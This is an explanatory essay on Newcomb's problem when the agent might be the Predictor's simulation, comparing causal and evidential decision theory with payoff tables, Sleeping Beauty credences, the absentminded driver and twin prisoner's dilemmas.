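Aaronson presented the argument on his blog in November 2005, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. He had previously thought the whole problem was contradictory. He defined "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, so a Predictor who can predict your behaviour contains another copy of you. If you pinch yourself to prove that you are the real one, the copy does the same. He also thought the argument sidesteps the mystery of free will. It may be mysterious how your free will could influence the output of the Predictor's run, but no more so than how it influences the output of your own brain.

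In his 2013 essay, Aaronson described the person and the simulation as two entities that are "tethered together" and have common interests. He called this the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him, and dated the idea to about 2002. Neal had the idea earlier, and recalled in his 2006 paper that he had written an article on it twenty years before, which the journal *Mind* rejected. He later found it strange that philosophers had so often imagined a Predictor who simulates people but had not noticed that one might be the simulation, and he gave Lewis's account of the replica as an example.

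In his 2006 paper, Neal also uses the idea against an argument of Nozick's. Nozick imagined a friend who can see into both boxes. Whatever the friend saw, he would want the agent to take both, so the agent should take both. Neal replies that if the agent is the Predictor's run, the friend may not be there, and if he is there and understands the situation, he will advise taking one box. The second claim holds only if the friend is also unsure whether he is in a simulation. A friend who knew he was looking into the real box would know he was talking to the original and would still recommend both. But the agent can't rely on what that friend would advise unless it knows that it is the original.

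### Four states instead of two

Neal's 2026 paper works out the argument in detail. The agent may be the original or the predictor's run, and the other run may take one box or two, so there are four possible states. The sums are the amounts the original receives.

| | Agent is the original; Predictor's run took one | Agent is the original; Predictor's run took both | Agent is the Predictor's run; original takes one | Agent is the Predictor's run; original takes both |
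|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Two-boxing is better in the first two columns and one-boxing in the last two, so neither act dominates. CDT has to weigh the columns by how likely they are. Neal assumes that nothing the agent knows, including its own decision, is a clue to which run it is, and gives each position a probability of 1/2. The gain from one-boxing under CDT is then

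½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the same figure. The figure doesn't depend on R, the Predictor's accuracy, because the gain is the same whatever the other run does.

Neal also averages the payoffs over the two positions. If the other run takes one box, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 on average and two-boxing is worth $500,500. If the other run takes both, the averages are $500,500 and $1,000. One-boxing is $499,500 better in each case, so a dominance argument now supports one-boxing.

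EDT needs R. The other run makes the same choice as the agent with probability R, so each state in which they match has a probability of R/2, and each state in which they differ has a probability of (1 − R)/2. This gives

V(one box) = R × $1,000,000 + ((1 − R)/2) × $1,001,000

V(both boxes) = R × $1,000 + ((1 − R)/2) × $1,001,000.

The last terms cancel, so one-boxing gains $999,000 × R. When R is 0.99, the gain is $989,010, nearly twice CDT's figure.

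The two theories differ because CDT counts only what this one run's choice brings about, whereas EDT also counts what the choice indicates about the other run. If the agent takes one box, the other run does so with probability R. If the agent takes both, that probability is 1 − R. One-boxing therefore raises it by 2R − 1. It is worth $499,500 on average for the other run to take one box, just as it is for the agent, because the other run is also equally likely to be in either position. EDT's gain is therefore

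$499,500 + (2R − 1) × $499,500 = $999,000 × R.

At R = 0.5, the agent's choice gives no evidence about the other run's choice, so the second term is zero and the theories agree. At R = 1, EDT's gain is double CDT's. Neal explains that there are two of "you", and that each gains $499,500 by one-boxing, or $999,000 together. Below 0.5, one-boxing is evidence that the other run two-boxes, so EDT's gain is smaller than CDT's, but it is still positive at any accuracy above zero. When the Predictor doesn't run the agent, EDT favours one-boxing only if the accuracy is above 0.5005.

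CDT's gain is independent of accuracy only if the Predictor's mistakes come from differences between the two runs. Neal also mentions a perfect simulation followed by a careless assistant who sometimes fills the box wrongly. The Predictor's run then has less influence on the box. If the assistant gets it right with probability R, one-boxing by the Predictor's run raises the chance of a full box from 1 − R to R, and CDT's gain is

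½ × (2R − 1) × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000.

That is $489,500 if R is 0.99, and it is positive only if R is above 0.5005, the usual threshold for EDT.

Cooper and colleagues distinguish the simulation argument from arguments for theories like FDT. Under FDT, one decision determines both the prediction and what the original does. In the simulation argument, the agent influences only one of these, depending on whether it is the original or the predictor's run.

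Causal decision theorists who think that acting otherwise would have taken a small miracle can therefore use the argument. If the re-run is exact, the two runs can't choose differently, so four of the eight payoffs in the table are impossible. A theorist who accepts miracles still uses those payoffs. If the Predictor's run alone had broken the rules and taken both boxes, the original would have taken one box and found it empty. CDT therefore still gives a gain of $499,500 from one-boxing. The selective version of CDT excludes the four impossible payoffs. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000 whichever run the agent is, so the gain is $999,000, as it is for EDT when R is 1.

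### How much doubt is enough

The agent doesn't have to think that it is equally likely to be either run. Let *c* be its credence (its degree of belief) that it is the Predictor's run. CDT favours one-boxing when

*c* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *c*) × $1,000,

that is, when 1,001,000 × *c* > 1,000, or *c* > 1/1001. A doubt of about one in a thousand is enough.

The threshold is low because the first box holds so little compared with the second. If the first box holds *t* and the second may hold *m*, the threshold is *t*/(*m* + *t*). With $900,000 in the first box, the sum that few one-boxers were comfortable leaving behind, the agent needs a credence of 9/19, or about 47%. At a credence of 1/2, CDT recommends leaving behind any sum under $1 million in the first box.

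This program follows CDT, and `doubt` is its credence that it is the Predictor's run:

```
def choose(doubt):
    gain = doubt * 1000000 - (1 - doubt) * 1000
    if gain > 0:
        return "one box"
    else:
        return "both boxes"
```

Suppose the Predictor runs the program, fills the box accordingly, and lets the original run it again with the same `doubt`. If `doubt` is 0, both runs return "both boxes" and the original gets $1,000. If it is 0.005, both return "one box" and the original gets $1 million. The original would have been right to have no doubt, since it is the original, but this would have cost it $999,000. This gain doesn't show that the doubt is reasonable, just as paying someone to believe that the moon is made of cheese would be no evidence about the moon. The argument therefore needs its first three steps, which are supposed to show that the agent really doesn't know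 which run it is.

### Whether the Predictor has to run the agent

Readers of Aaronson's 2005 post questioned the first step. One, who signed as Wolfgang, pointed out that the Predictor has to forecast only which boxes a person takes, which might mean simulating only a small part of her brain. Aaronson answered that she can base her choice on anything in her mind. Another reader doubted this, because people's computing power is limited. Aaronson clarified that the Predictor needs to create another copy of her only at the moment she is choosing.

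Wolfgang also supposed that the argument had become famous and everyone accepted it. The Predictor could then check whether a person knew the argument and agreed with it, instead of simulating them. It would predict that everyone would take one box, and would fill the opaque box every time, so everyone would do better by taking both.

A human who takes one box because she might be the Predictor's simulation faces a serious difficulty, because her choice is easy to predict without one. If she realises this, she has less reason to think that she might be a simulation, and CDT may again recommend taking both boxes. But the Predictor's quick check would then give the wrong forecast. To stay accurate, the Predictor would have to follow her reasoning as far as she takes it, which comes close to simulating her. None of this matters for a digital agent that knows the Predictor has its code and has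 run it.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction even if the Predictor doesn't simulate the agent. Perhaps whether an agent identifies with something should depend only on how that thing behaves or functions, so an agent should treat anything it believes will act exactly as it does as an exact copy. This would extend the argument to many more Predictors, but it gives up the original reason for the agent's ignorance. An agent could be a simulated run that wonders which run it is, but it is much harder to see how it could be a row in a table of forecasts, since a row has no thoughts.

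### Looking for a sign

An agent can't find out which run it is by pinching itself, because both runs do it. A notice in the room that reads "You are the original" fails for the same reason if the Predictor also puts it in the simulated room. If only the real room has the notice, and the agent knows this, it can tell which run it is, but the two runs no longer receive the same inputs. An agent that follows CDT would then take one box when there is no notice, because it would know that its choice determines what goes into the real box, and take both when it sees the notice. The Predictor would forecast one-boxing, and the original would leave with $1,001,000. So to predict such agents correctly, the Predictor has to keep them from knowing which run they are.

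A reader of Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, a later post on free will, asked what the simulated agent finds when it opens the box. Another reader answered that the Predictor has what it needs by then and could end the simulation. If it did, an agent that got to open the box would learn that it was the original, but too late to affect its choice.

This works only if the agent's choice is final before it opens either box. If the agent could open the second box and then decide whether to take the $1,000 as well, it would in effect be choosing between transparent boxes. The original would learn from the contents that it was the original, unless the Predictor continued the simulation and showed the simulated agent something too.

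One might also deny that the agent needs a credence about which run it is. An observer who knows its code can work out what both runs will do and how much the original will get without asking which run is "me". Aaronson considers a similar reply to puzzles about copied minds. He objects that agents want to know what they should expect to see, and they learn from this reply only that they will expect whatever their code makes them expect. Similarly, knowing that it will do whatever its code makes it do doesn't help an agent choose.

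### A run without experiences

One can also object to the second step by stipulating that the Predictor's run is a zombie, so the agent can tell that she is the original because she is conscious.

The usual reply is that the Predictor's run would be less accurate if the agent could tell from being conscious that she is the original. Suppose she takes both boxes because she notices that she is conscious, while the run, which has no experiences to notice, takes only the opaque box. The Predictor then fills that box and she gets $1,001,000, so the prediction was wrong. An accurate run has to reason exactly as she does, so it would also take both boxes, and the Predictor would leave the opaque box empty.

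This reply shows that she can't use her knowledge to get the million, but it doesn't show that she lacks that knowledge. If the predictor's run has no experiences, it may have no beliefs either, and then everyone who believed "I am the original" was right. CDT starts from what the agent believes, and if she is certain that she is the original, it recommends two-boxing.

But she has to be very sure that the Predictor's run isn't conscious. Suppose she thinks that, if it is conscious, she is equally likely to be either run. If she thinks there is only a 1% chance that it is conscious, her credence that she is the Predictor's run is about 0.5%. One-boxing is then better by 0.005 × $1,000,000 − 0.995 × $1,000 = $4,005. CDT recommends two-boxing only if she is more than 99.8% sure that the run isn't conscious. An author can stipulate in a story that it isn't, but a person facing such a Predictor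 would need a theory of consciousness to justify that much confidence, and no theory is well enough established to do so.

The objection doesn't help an agent that has no experiences in either run, and the ten-line program presumably has none. Even if such an agent can represent probabilities, it can't use consciousness to tell which run it is in.

### A run that cares only for itself

All the sums in Neal's table go to the original. The last step of the argument therefore assumes that the agent wants the original to have the money even if the agent is itself the Predictor's run. Aaronson treated this as part of the problem in the discussion below his 2005 post, where he said the agent's goal is to maximise what the "you" in the real world earns. The forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* makes the same assumption and admits that the theory may fail here, but adds that anyone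 designing an agent would probably want it to behave this way. Neal's 2006 paper mentions an agent who had always planned to give the money to charity. That agent has no difficulty, because it makes no difference to the charity which run the agent is.

Suppose instead that the agent in the Predictor's run cares only about what happens to itself. Neal expects it to stop existing soon after it chooses, whatever it chooses, so one-boxing gains nothing in the last two columns of the table. The usual disagreement between CDT and EDT then returns. Under CDT, the gain from one-boxing is ½ × (−$1,000) = −$500, so the agent should take both boxes. Under EDT, with R at 0.99, the gain is ½ × ($990,000 − $11,000) = $489,500, so the agent should take one.

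Neal thinks this sort of selfishness would be bizarre, because the simulated participant has nearly the same thoughts as the real one and is never sure that she isn't the real one. He also doubts that it is coherent. It requires her to care about "me" in a way that has nothing to do with how much anyone resembles her. But who she is changes from minute to minute, so she would have no reason to care about her future self. Since choices affect only the future, she would then have no selfish reason to choose one thing over another.

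An ordinary egoist in the Predictor's run can coherently care about her future self but not about the original. She cares about her future self because that person will continue her present life and remember it. The original won't remember the run, so to the egoist in it, the original is more like a twin than a future self. Her indifference is still rather odd, because both of them remember being the person the Predictor copied, and that person would have wanted the money for either of them.

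The argument works even if the agent would care only slightly about the original. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the original or the Predictor's run, and that as the Predictor's run it would value a dollar for the original at a fraction *w* of a dollar for itself. CDT then favours one-boxing when ½ × *w* × $1,000,000 > ½ × $1,000, or *w* > 1/1000.

An agent that selfish would also have a reason to put off choosing for as long as it can, because if it is the Predictor's run, it will probably stop existing once it has chosen. The table leaves out this motive.

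### Whether it is still Newcomb's problem

In the usual story, the agent knows that the box is already full or empty. An agent that might be the Predictor's run doesn't know this. If someone in the room announces that the Predictor has made its forecast, the announcement is true only if the listener is the original. Two-boxers can therefore say that the argument is about a different problem. They argued that nothing the agent does can affect what is in the box, but in the simulation case the agent's choice might affect it.

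Neal accepts that this may be right. One of his conditions for a Newcomb problem is that participants are sure about the setup, and a participant who wonders whether she is simulated is not sure. He concludes that if simulation breaks the rules, there can't be a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect Predictor. If simulation is allowed, CDT recommends one-boxing when the Predictor is nearly perfect. He thinks EDT loses some of its support either way, because much of its appeal comes from the intuition that one should take one box when the Predictor is almost never wrong.

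This conclusion depends on Neal's view that only a simulation could be so accurate. In 2006, he said it was up to his opponents to suggest another method that doesn't involve backward causation. Nobody has a convincing one for human beings, but it's easy to find one for simpler agents. The table of the ten-line program's sixteen choices is never wrong, and an advocate of EDT can use that case instead.

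An agent that doubts whether its room is real may also doubt the rest of the setup. Neal admits that a participant in such a situation would have good reason to worry that there is no real participant and no money, but he sets this aside. A reader of Aaronson's 2005 post thought it simpler to suppose that the Predictor is a magician who changes the contents of the box after the choice. Neither possibility favors two-boxing, because both choices are worth nothing if there is no money, and CDT also recommends one-boxing if the Predictor can change the contents afterwards.

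### Predictors that don't run the agent

If the Predictor relies on birthplace, library records or a gene, the agent can't be a run that determines what goes into the box, because there is no such run. CDT and EDT then disagree in the usual way. Neal says the simulation case doesn't directly help to decide between the theories, since both recommend one-boxing in it. He defends CDT in the other cases on separate grounds.

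However, Neal assumes that participants know which method the Predictor uses. Suppose a participant is 99% sure that it relies on statistics but thinks there is a 1% chance that it runs a conscious simulation of her. Under CDT she should take one box, by the same calculation that applies when she doubts whether the run is conscious. Neal's advice to take both boxes is therefore right under CDT only if she is about 99.8% sure that nobody is simulating her. Human beings can be that sure at present because nobody has the technology to simulate them, but a computer program usually can't, because anyone with a copy can run it.

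The argument also fails if the agent knows which of two matching agents it is. Cooper and colleagues mention a prisoner's dilemma between twins whose choices are linked. Each twin does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. The twins wear shoes of different colours, so each can look down and see which one she is. She therefore can't suppose that she might be her sister. CDT tells her to betray, and if both twins follow it, they both do worse than if neither had betrayed.

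## Dividing belief among several runs and unreliable predictors

When the Predictor runs the agent exactly once, an agent that can't tell whether it is the Predictor's run or the real one can give each a probability of 1/2. Dividing belief is harder when the number of runs depends on chance. CDT multiplies the million dollars by the agent's credence that it is the Predictor's run, so this division can change what CDT recommends.

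Philosophers have argued about the same question in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty, a volunteer, to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that makes her forget Monday. Beauty knows all this, and every awakening seems the same to her. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads?

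Halfers answer 1/2, arguing that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. Thirders answer 1/3, because about a third of her awakenings would follow heads if the researchers repeated the experiment many times. Both divide the probability of tails evenly between the two days, so halfers give each tails awakening a probability of 1/4 and thirders give it 1/3.

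### A Predictor that sometimes simulates

Cooper and colleagues build the same structure into a Newcomb problem with a Predictor that is right 75% of the time. The Predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the second box or leaves it empty at random, so it is right half the time. On tails, it runs the agent and fills the box only if the agent takes one box in that run, so it is always right. The agent chooses once on heads and twice on tails.

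| Where the agent might be | Expected number of runs | Halfer's credence | Thirder's credence | Gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, heads | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | −$1,000 |
| Original, tails | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | −$1,000 |
| Predictor's run, tails | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | +$1,000,000 |

Under CDT, the gain from one-boxing is

halfer: ¼ × $1,000,000 − ¾ × $1,000 = $249,250

thirder: ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000 ≈ $332,667.

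Both should take one box, but only the thirder's figure has a simple relation to what the agent would want before any run begins. A policy of one-boxing earns $750,000 on average, and two-boxing earns 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $251,000, so one-boxing is $499,000 better. This difference equals the thirder's gain multiplied by 1.5, the expected number of runs.

Half the time there is a Predictor's run, whose one-boxing adds $1,000,000, and there is always an original, whose one-boxing costs $1,000. The ex ante gain from one-boxing is therefore ½ × $1,000,000 − 1 × $1,000. A thirder weights each position by the expected number of runs in it and divides by the total, 1.5, so the thirder's expected gain is the ex ante gain divided by 1.5. A halfer gives too much weight to the original on heads.

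The difference can change the agent's choice. Suppose the first box holds $400,000 instead of $1,000. Always one-boxing still earns $750,000 on average, and always two-boxing earns $650,000. The thirder's gain from one-boxing is ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $400,000, or about $66,667, so she takes one box. The halfer's gain is ¼ × $1,000,000 − ¾ × $400,000 = −$50,000, so she takes both and earns $100,000 less on average than the thirder.

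In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer considers additive games, in which the total payout is a sum of amounts that each depend on a single choice. He proves that a thirder who follows CDT always maximises her expected payout ex ante in these games, while a halfer who follows CDT sometimes doesn't.

The halfer in Sleeping Beauty can be exploited with bets too. Suppose that at every awakening someone offers Beauty a bet that pays her $1.10 if the coin landed heads and costs her $1 if it landed tails. A halfer who follows CDT expects to gain five cents from the bet and accepts. On tails she accepts twice and loses $2, so on average she loses ½ × $2 − ½ × $1.10 = 45 cents. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) devised this bet in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* but had no firm view about which rule was right.

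A halfer can avoid the loss by following EDT instead. If accepting the bet is a sign that she accepts it at every awakening, she expects to lose $2 on tails, so she declines. EDT also works for halfers in the 75% problem, where it gives them exactly the ex ante gain of $499,000.

Thirders who follow EDT count some effects twice. With $600,000 in the first box, they value one-boxing at about $833,000 and two-boxing at about $767,000, although two-boxing earns $100,000 more ex ante. Thirding therefore goes better with CDT, and halfing with EDT. But *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2017) describes a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem in which followers of EDT accept bets that together guarantee a loss, whether they are halfers or thirders.

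### The absentminded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's main example is a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. He knows that when he reaches an exit, he won't be able to tell which one it is.

If he must do the same thing at both exits, he should drive on and settle for the motel. But he can do better by choosing at random at each exit. If he drives on with probability *p*, his expected payoff is

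4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²,

which is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

Under thirding, the driver has no reason to abandon this plan when he reaches an exit, because leaving the highway and driving on are equally good. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so thirding gives a probability of 3/5 that he is at the first. Leaving is then worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Driving on is worth 2 at the first exit, because he may still get home, and 1 at the second, so on average it is also worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. Halfing would give a probability of 2/3 that he is at the first exit. Driving on would then be worth 5/3 and leaving only 4/3, so he would abandon the plan.

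These calculations take what he does at the other exit as fixed. He might instead assume that he will use the same probability there as he adopts now. With thirding, he then leaves the highway with probability 5/9, which lowers his expected payoff to about 1.19. This is the same double counting as in EDT with thirding. Piccione and Rubinstein found both assumptions appealing and called the conflict a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and at an exit, and that this is not inconsistent.

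### What "compatible" means

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the best ex ante policy is always compatible with CDT plus thirding if the agent's policy affects the world only through exact copies of the agent, each of which can randomise independently. A policy is compatible if, when the agent expects every run to follow it, no run can do better by choosing differently.

To see why, suppose every run one-boxes with probability *p*, and let *U*(*p*) be the expected payoff. If every run raises *p* by a tiny amount, the change in *U* is that amount multiplied by the gain from one-boxing in each position and by the expected number of runs there, summed over all positions. (The effect of two runs changing their choices together is too small to matter.) A thirder who follows CDT computes the same sum and divides it by the expected number of runs:

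CDT's gain from one-boxing = *U*′(*p*) / expected number of runs,

where *U*′(*p*) is the slope of *U* at *p*. If the best policy is mixed, the slope there is zero, so both acts look equally good to each run. If the best policy is always to one-box, the slope at *p* = 1 can't be negative, or a smaller *p* would do better. In either case, no run has a reason to deviate.

However, the slope is also zero at a minimum, and at a local maximum that is lower than another. So a compatible policy can be far from the best. Suppose an agent must choose left or right twice, and forgets the first choice before making the second. Choosing right both times is best, choosing left both times is second best, and a mismatch is worst. If the agent expects its other choice to be left, it should choose left now, so always choosing left is compatible too.

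*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) shows that this gap also matters for computation. Gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a policy in whatever direction improves it, can find compatible policies, but finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case.

In the 75% problem, and in the simpler one where the Predictor runs the agent once, *U* increases linearly with *p*. One-boxing is therefore the only compatible policy, and CDT with thirding recommends it.

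### Treating other predictors as simulations

Cooper and colleagues ask how far they can extend Piccione and Rubinstein's result to things that depend on the agent's policy without being copies of it. In their main example, the twins Dorothea and Theodora have robbed a bank, and each may cooperate with her sister or betray her. Theodora has to decide twice, with a drug to make her forget the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only she does. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

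1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

Dorothea can get exactly this formula by imagining that Theodora runs three simulations of her on each occasion, follows the majority with a probability of 5/6, and otherwise does the opposite. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so by thirding she assigns a probability of 1/7 to being the real one. Three policies are compatible with CDT: never cooperating (expected payoff about 2.08), cooperating with a probability of about 0.36 (about 1.68), and cooperating with a probability of about 0.88 (about 2.19). The last is the best policy available and the second is the worst, but CDT with thirding doesn't determine which of the three she should adopt.

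This kind of model works only for some formulas. If several runs choose independently, the probability of any particular combination of choices is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. The probability of each forecast must therefore be a polynomial in *p* and 1 − *p* that can be written with no negative coefficients. A predictor that forecasts one-boxing with probability 4*p*(1 − *p*) breaks this rule. It never forecasts one-boxing if the agent always two-boxes, so it must forecast two-boxing whenever every run takes both boxes. If *p* is 1/2, that can happen however many runs there are, but under the formula the predictor is certain to forecast one-boxing.

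If a formula is continuous but isn't a suitable polynomial, Cooper and colleagues approximate it with more and more simulations. The best policies for each approximation are compatible with CDT and thirding in that approximation, and they approach the best policies for the real problem. Cooper and colleagues can also fit a simulation model only to small changes around the policy that the agent expects to follow. This requires the formula to be differentiable (to have a definite slope everywhere), and it makes the best policy compatible with CDT and thirding without a series of approximations.

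Their last method, which they call "Generalised Generalised Thirding", doesn't use simulations. It gives a weight to each thing that depends on the agent's policy and multiplies the weight by the expected number of times that thing acts. These products, scaled to add up to 1, are the agent's credences about which of these things it is. For each thing, the method also specifies how the agent's choice would affect the thing's behaviour if the agent were that thing. The weight and this effect together must match how quickly the thing's behaviour changes when the policy changes slightly.

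For a Predictor that is 75% accurate, the agent can give the forecast and the original a weight of 1 each. It then has a credence of 1/2 that it is the forecast, in which case one-boxing gives the box a 75% chance of being full and two-boxing a 25% chance. Under CDT, one-boxing gains

½ × 0.5 × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $249,500.

Multiplying this by the total weight of 2 again gives the ex ante gain of $499,000. The method also allows the forecast to have a weight of 3, as long as each choice then has a third of the effect. The agent's credence that it is the forecast rises to 3/4, but the total weight is now 4, and multiplying CDT's gain by 4 still gives $499,000.

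Cooper and colleagues prove that every permitted set of weights leads to the same compatible policies, and that these always include the best one if the formula is differentiable. This is an impressive result about policies, but a number is hard to regard as the agent's belief about where it is if the agent may equally well choose 1/2 or 3/4. Cooper and colleagues want beliefs that justify good policies, and so much freedom in choosing them weakens the justification.

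They also judge policies by EDT's standard rather than CDT's. If the Predictor reads the agent's genes at birth, committing to one-boxing later in life is evidence that the box is full but doesn't help to fill it. A causal decision theorist who saw nothing wrong with two-boxing in that case doesn't need the new beliefs.

Every version of the approach fails when the prediction depends discontinuously on the agent's policy. Suppose a demon gives an agent a bottle of wine, which it poisoned the day before if the agent's policy gave drinking any positive probability. Good wine is worth 1 to the agent, not drinking is worth 0, and poisoned wine is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink, since any chance of drinking means the wine is poisoned. But if the agent expects to follow this policy, CDT recommends drinking. If it is the real agent, the wine is safe and drinking it would gain 1. If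 it is the demon's forecast, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink anyway.

No reasonable way of dividing belief prevents this. Cooper and colleagues prove this for any theory that gives some credence to an exact copy of the agent whenever one exists, and none to situations that the agent's policy rules out. To avoid the problem, the agent would have to be certain that it isn't the one holding the glass, or give some credence to a bottle of poisoned wine that it knows doesn't exist.

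### A vote among three runs

Neal considers a Predictor whose simulations are slightly unreliable, so it runs three and follows the majority. The original and the three simulated participants each take one box with probability *p*, independently of one another. At least two of the simulated participants take one box with probability

*q* = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

The original's expected payoff is

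*u* = $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*).

The slope of *u* is 6,000,000 × *p*(1 − *p*) − 1,000, which is zero when *p*(1 − *p*) = 1/6000. The best policy is to take one box with a probability of about 0.999833, which means taking both about one time in 6,000. This policy earns about 8 cents more on average than always taking one box. The original participant gains about 17 cents on average from occasionally taking the extra thousand. The risk of an empty box costs only about 8 cents, because the box is empty only if at least two of the three simulated participants take both boxes.

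A participant who doesn't know which of the four she is reaches the same result. She has a probability of 1/4 of being the original, who loses $1,000 by one-boxing, and 3/4 of being simulated. A simulated participant's choice matters only if the other two disagree, which has a probability of 2*p*(1 − *p*). Her gain from one-boxing is therefore

−¼ × $1,000 + ¾ × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000.

This is a quarter of the slope of *u*, as expected with four runs, and it is zero at *p* = 0.999833. Neal adds that the policy is stable. If the agent considers a slightly higher *p*, the gain becomes negative and she has a reason to lower *p* again. If she considers a slightly lower *p*, the gain becomes positive and she has a reason to raise it.

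Other policies are compatible too. The gain is also zero at *p* = 0.000167, the worst policy of all, which earns slightly less than $1,000. Always taking both boxes is compatible because the gain from one-boxing at *p* = 0 is −$250. A participant who expects the others to take both boxes has no reason to do anything else, so all four may get stuck on a policy that earns $1,000.

Neal concludes that the real and simulated participants can't simply be one person who necessarily makes one choice, because they do better when their choices can differ. This follows if each participant can toss their own coin. But Neal sets aside deterministic simulations, because a vote among runs that must agree is pointless.

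### When the runs have to agree

A Predictor might still run a deterministic agent three times, perhaps to guard against hardware faults. Exact re-runs all make the same choice, so *p* is 1 or 0. In either case 2*p*(1 − *p*) is zero, and Neal's formula gives

−¼ × $1,000 = −$250.

CDT with thirding therefore favours two-boxing by $250, whichever choice the agent expects from the other runs. Neal doesn't draw this consequence, but it follows from the formula. If the other two simulated runs agree, the third can't change the majority, so no simulated run can affect what is in the box. The original can still get an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes. Every run reasons this way, so the Predictor leaves the box empty and the original gets $1,000. If every run had taken one box, the original would have got $1 million.

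Being unsure which run it is therefore isn't enough to make a deterministic agent one-box. With a single exact re-run, the same theory favours one-boxing by $499,500. Adding two more identical runs makes it favour two-boxing, even though the Predictor learns nothing new from them.

The recommendation also depends on the rule the Predictor uses to combine the three runs. The Predictor might fill the box only if all three take one box, or if at least two do, or if at least one does. For a deterministic agent, these rules always give the same result because the runs never disagree, but CDT with thirding treats them differently.

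| The Predictor fills the box if | Gain from one-boxing, if the agent expects the other runs to one-box | Gain from one-boxing, if it expects them to two-box | Compatible policies without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three take one box | $749,750 | −$250 | One-boxing and two-boxing |
| at least two take one box | −$250 | −$250 | Two-boxing |
| at least one takes one box | −$250 | $749,750 | None |

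Under the first rule, any one run can prevent a unanimous vote, so an agent that expects one-boxing has a strong reason to one-box too. Under the last rule, the agent can't settle on either choice, because it would rather leave the one-boxing to the other runs if it expects one-boxing, but would rather take one box itself if it expects two-boxing.

The absentminded driver is in the same position if he can't randomise. If he plans to drive on at both exits, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either, so leaving is worth 2 and driving on is worth 1. If he plans to leave at every exit, he must be at the first, so he would rather drive on and leave at the next. Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem doesn't apply to him, because it is about the best policy for someone who can randomise separately each time.

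Cooper and colleagues warn that their version of CDT doesn't work well without randomisation, and give an example. An agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or pay nothing and take neither. The Predictor has already run the agent and put $3 in whichever box the run didn't take, or in a random box if the run took neither. If the two runs can randomise independently, the agent should pick a box by tossing a coin, which earns 50 cents on average. If they can't, both runs make the same choice, so any box the agent takes is empty and the best policy is to take neither. But CDT can't recommend this, because an agent that expects both runs to take neither box also expects the $3 to be in a random box, and so expects to gain 50 cents on average by paying $1 to take one.

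All these calculations assume that one run could choose differently while its duplicates' choices stay the same. Selective CDT excludes such outcomes, so it recommends one-boxing under all three of the Predictor's rules. Theories on which one choice settles the choices of every run also recommend one-boxing under all three.

Hardware faults can still make the runs differ. Suppose each simulated run independently has a small chance of returning the wrong choice. If that chance is above about one in 6,000, the other two simulated runs disagree often enough for CDT with thirding to favour one-boxing, whatever the agent expects the other runs to choose. The agent would then take one box if the Predictor's hardware fails this often, but both boxes if it never fails.

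## Choosing for every run at once

An agent that follows CDT with thirding considers outcomes in which one deterministic run differs from its exact duplicates. The replication argument has the agent compare only outcomes that can happen:

1. The Predictor's run and the original compute the same function on the same input.
2. A function has only one output for each input.
3. So either both runs take one box or both runs take two.
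4. The original gets $1,000,000 if both take one box, and $1,000 if both take two.
5. An agent should choose the act that belongs to the best outcome that can happen.
6. So the agent should take one box.

Extra re-runs make no difference, because they have to agree as well.

Most causal decision theorists can accept the first four steps, but they reject the fifth. The fact that two runs must match doesn't give either any influence over the other, just as crossing out a headline in one copy of a newspaper doesn't change it in another. Selective CDT is an exception, since it already excludes outcomes that the agent knows to be impossible.

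The newspaper comparison isn't quite fair, because each run works out its choice rather than receiving it ready-made. But a causal decision theorist can reply that neither run causes the other's choice. The dispute is about whether an agent should treat its choice as an event in one run or as the answer to a question that both runs are working on.

### The prisoner's dilemma between exact copies

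The argument doesn't need a Predictor. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting (betraying the other), but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In the paper that describes replicas, Lewis argued that this is two Newcomb problems side by side. Each of his prisoners may take $1,000 (defect) or leave it (cooperate), and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves the $1,000 behind. One prisoner's winnings are then:

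| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

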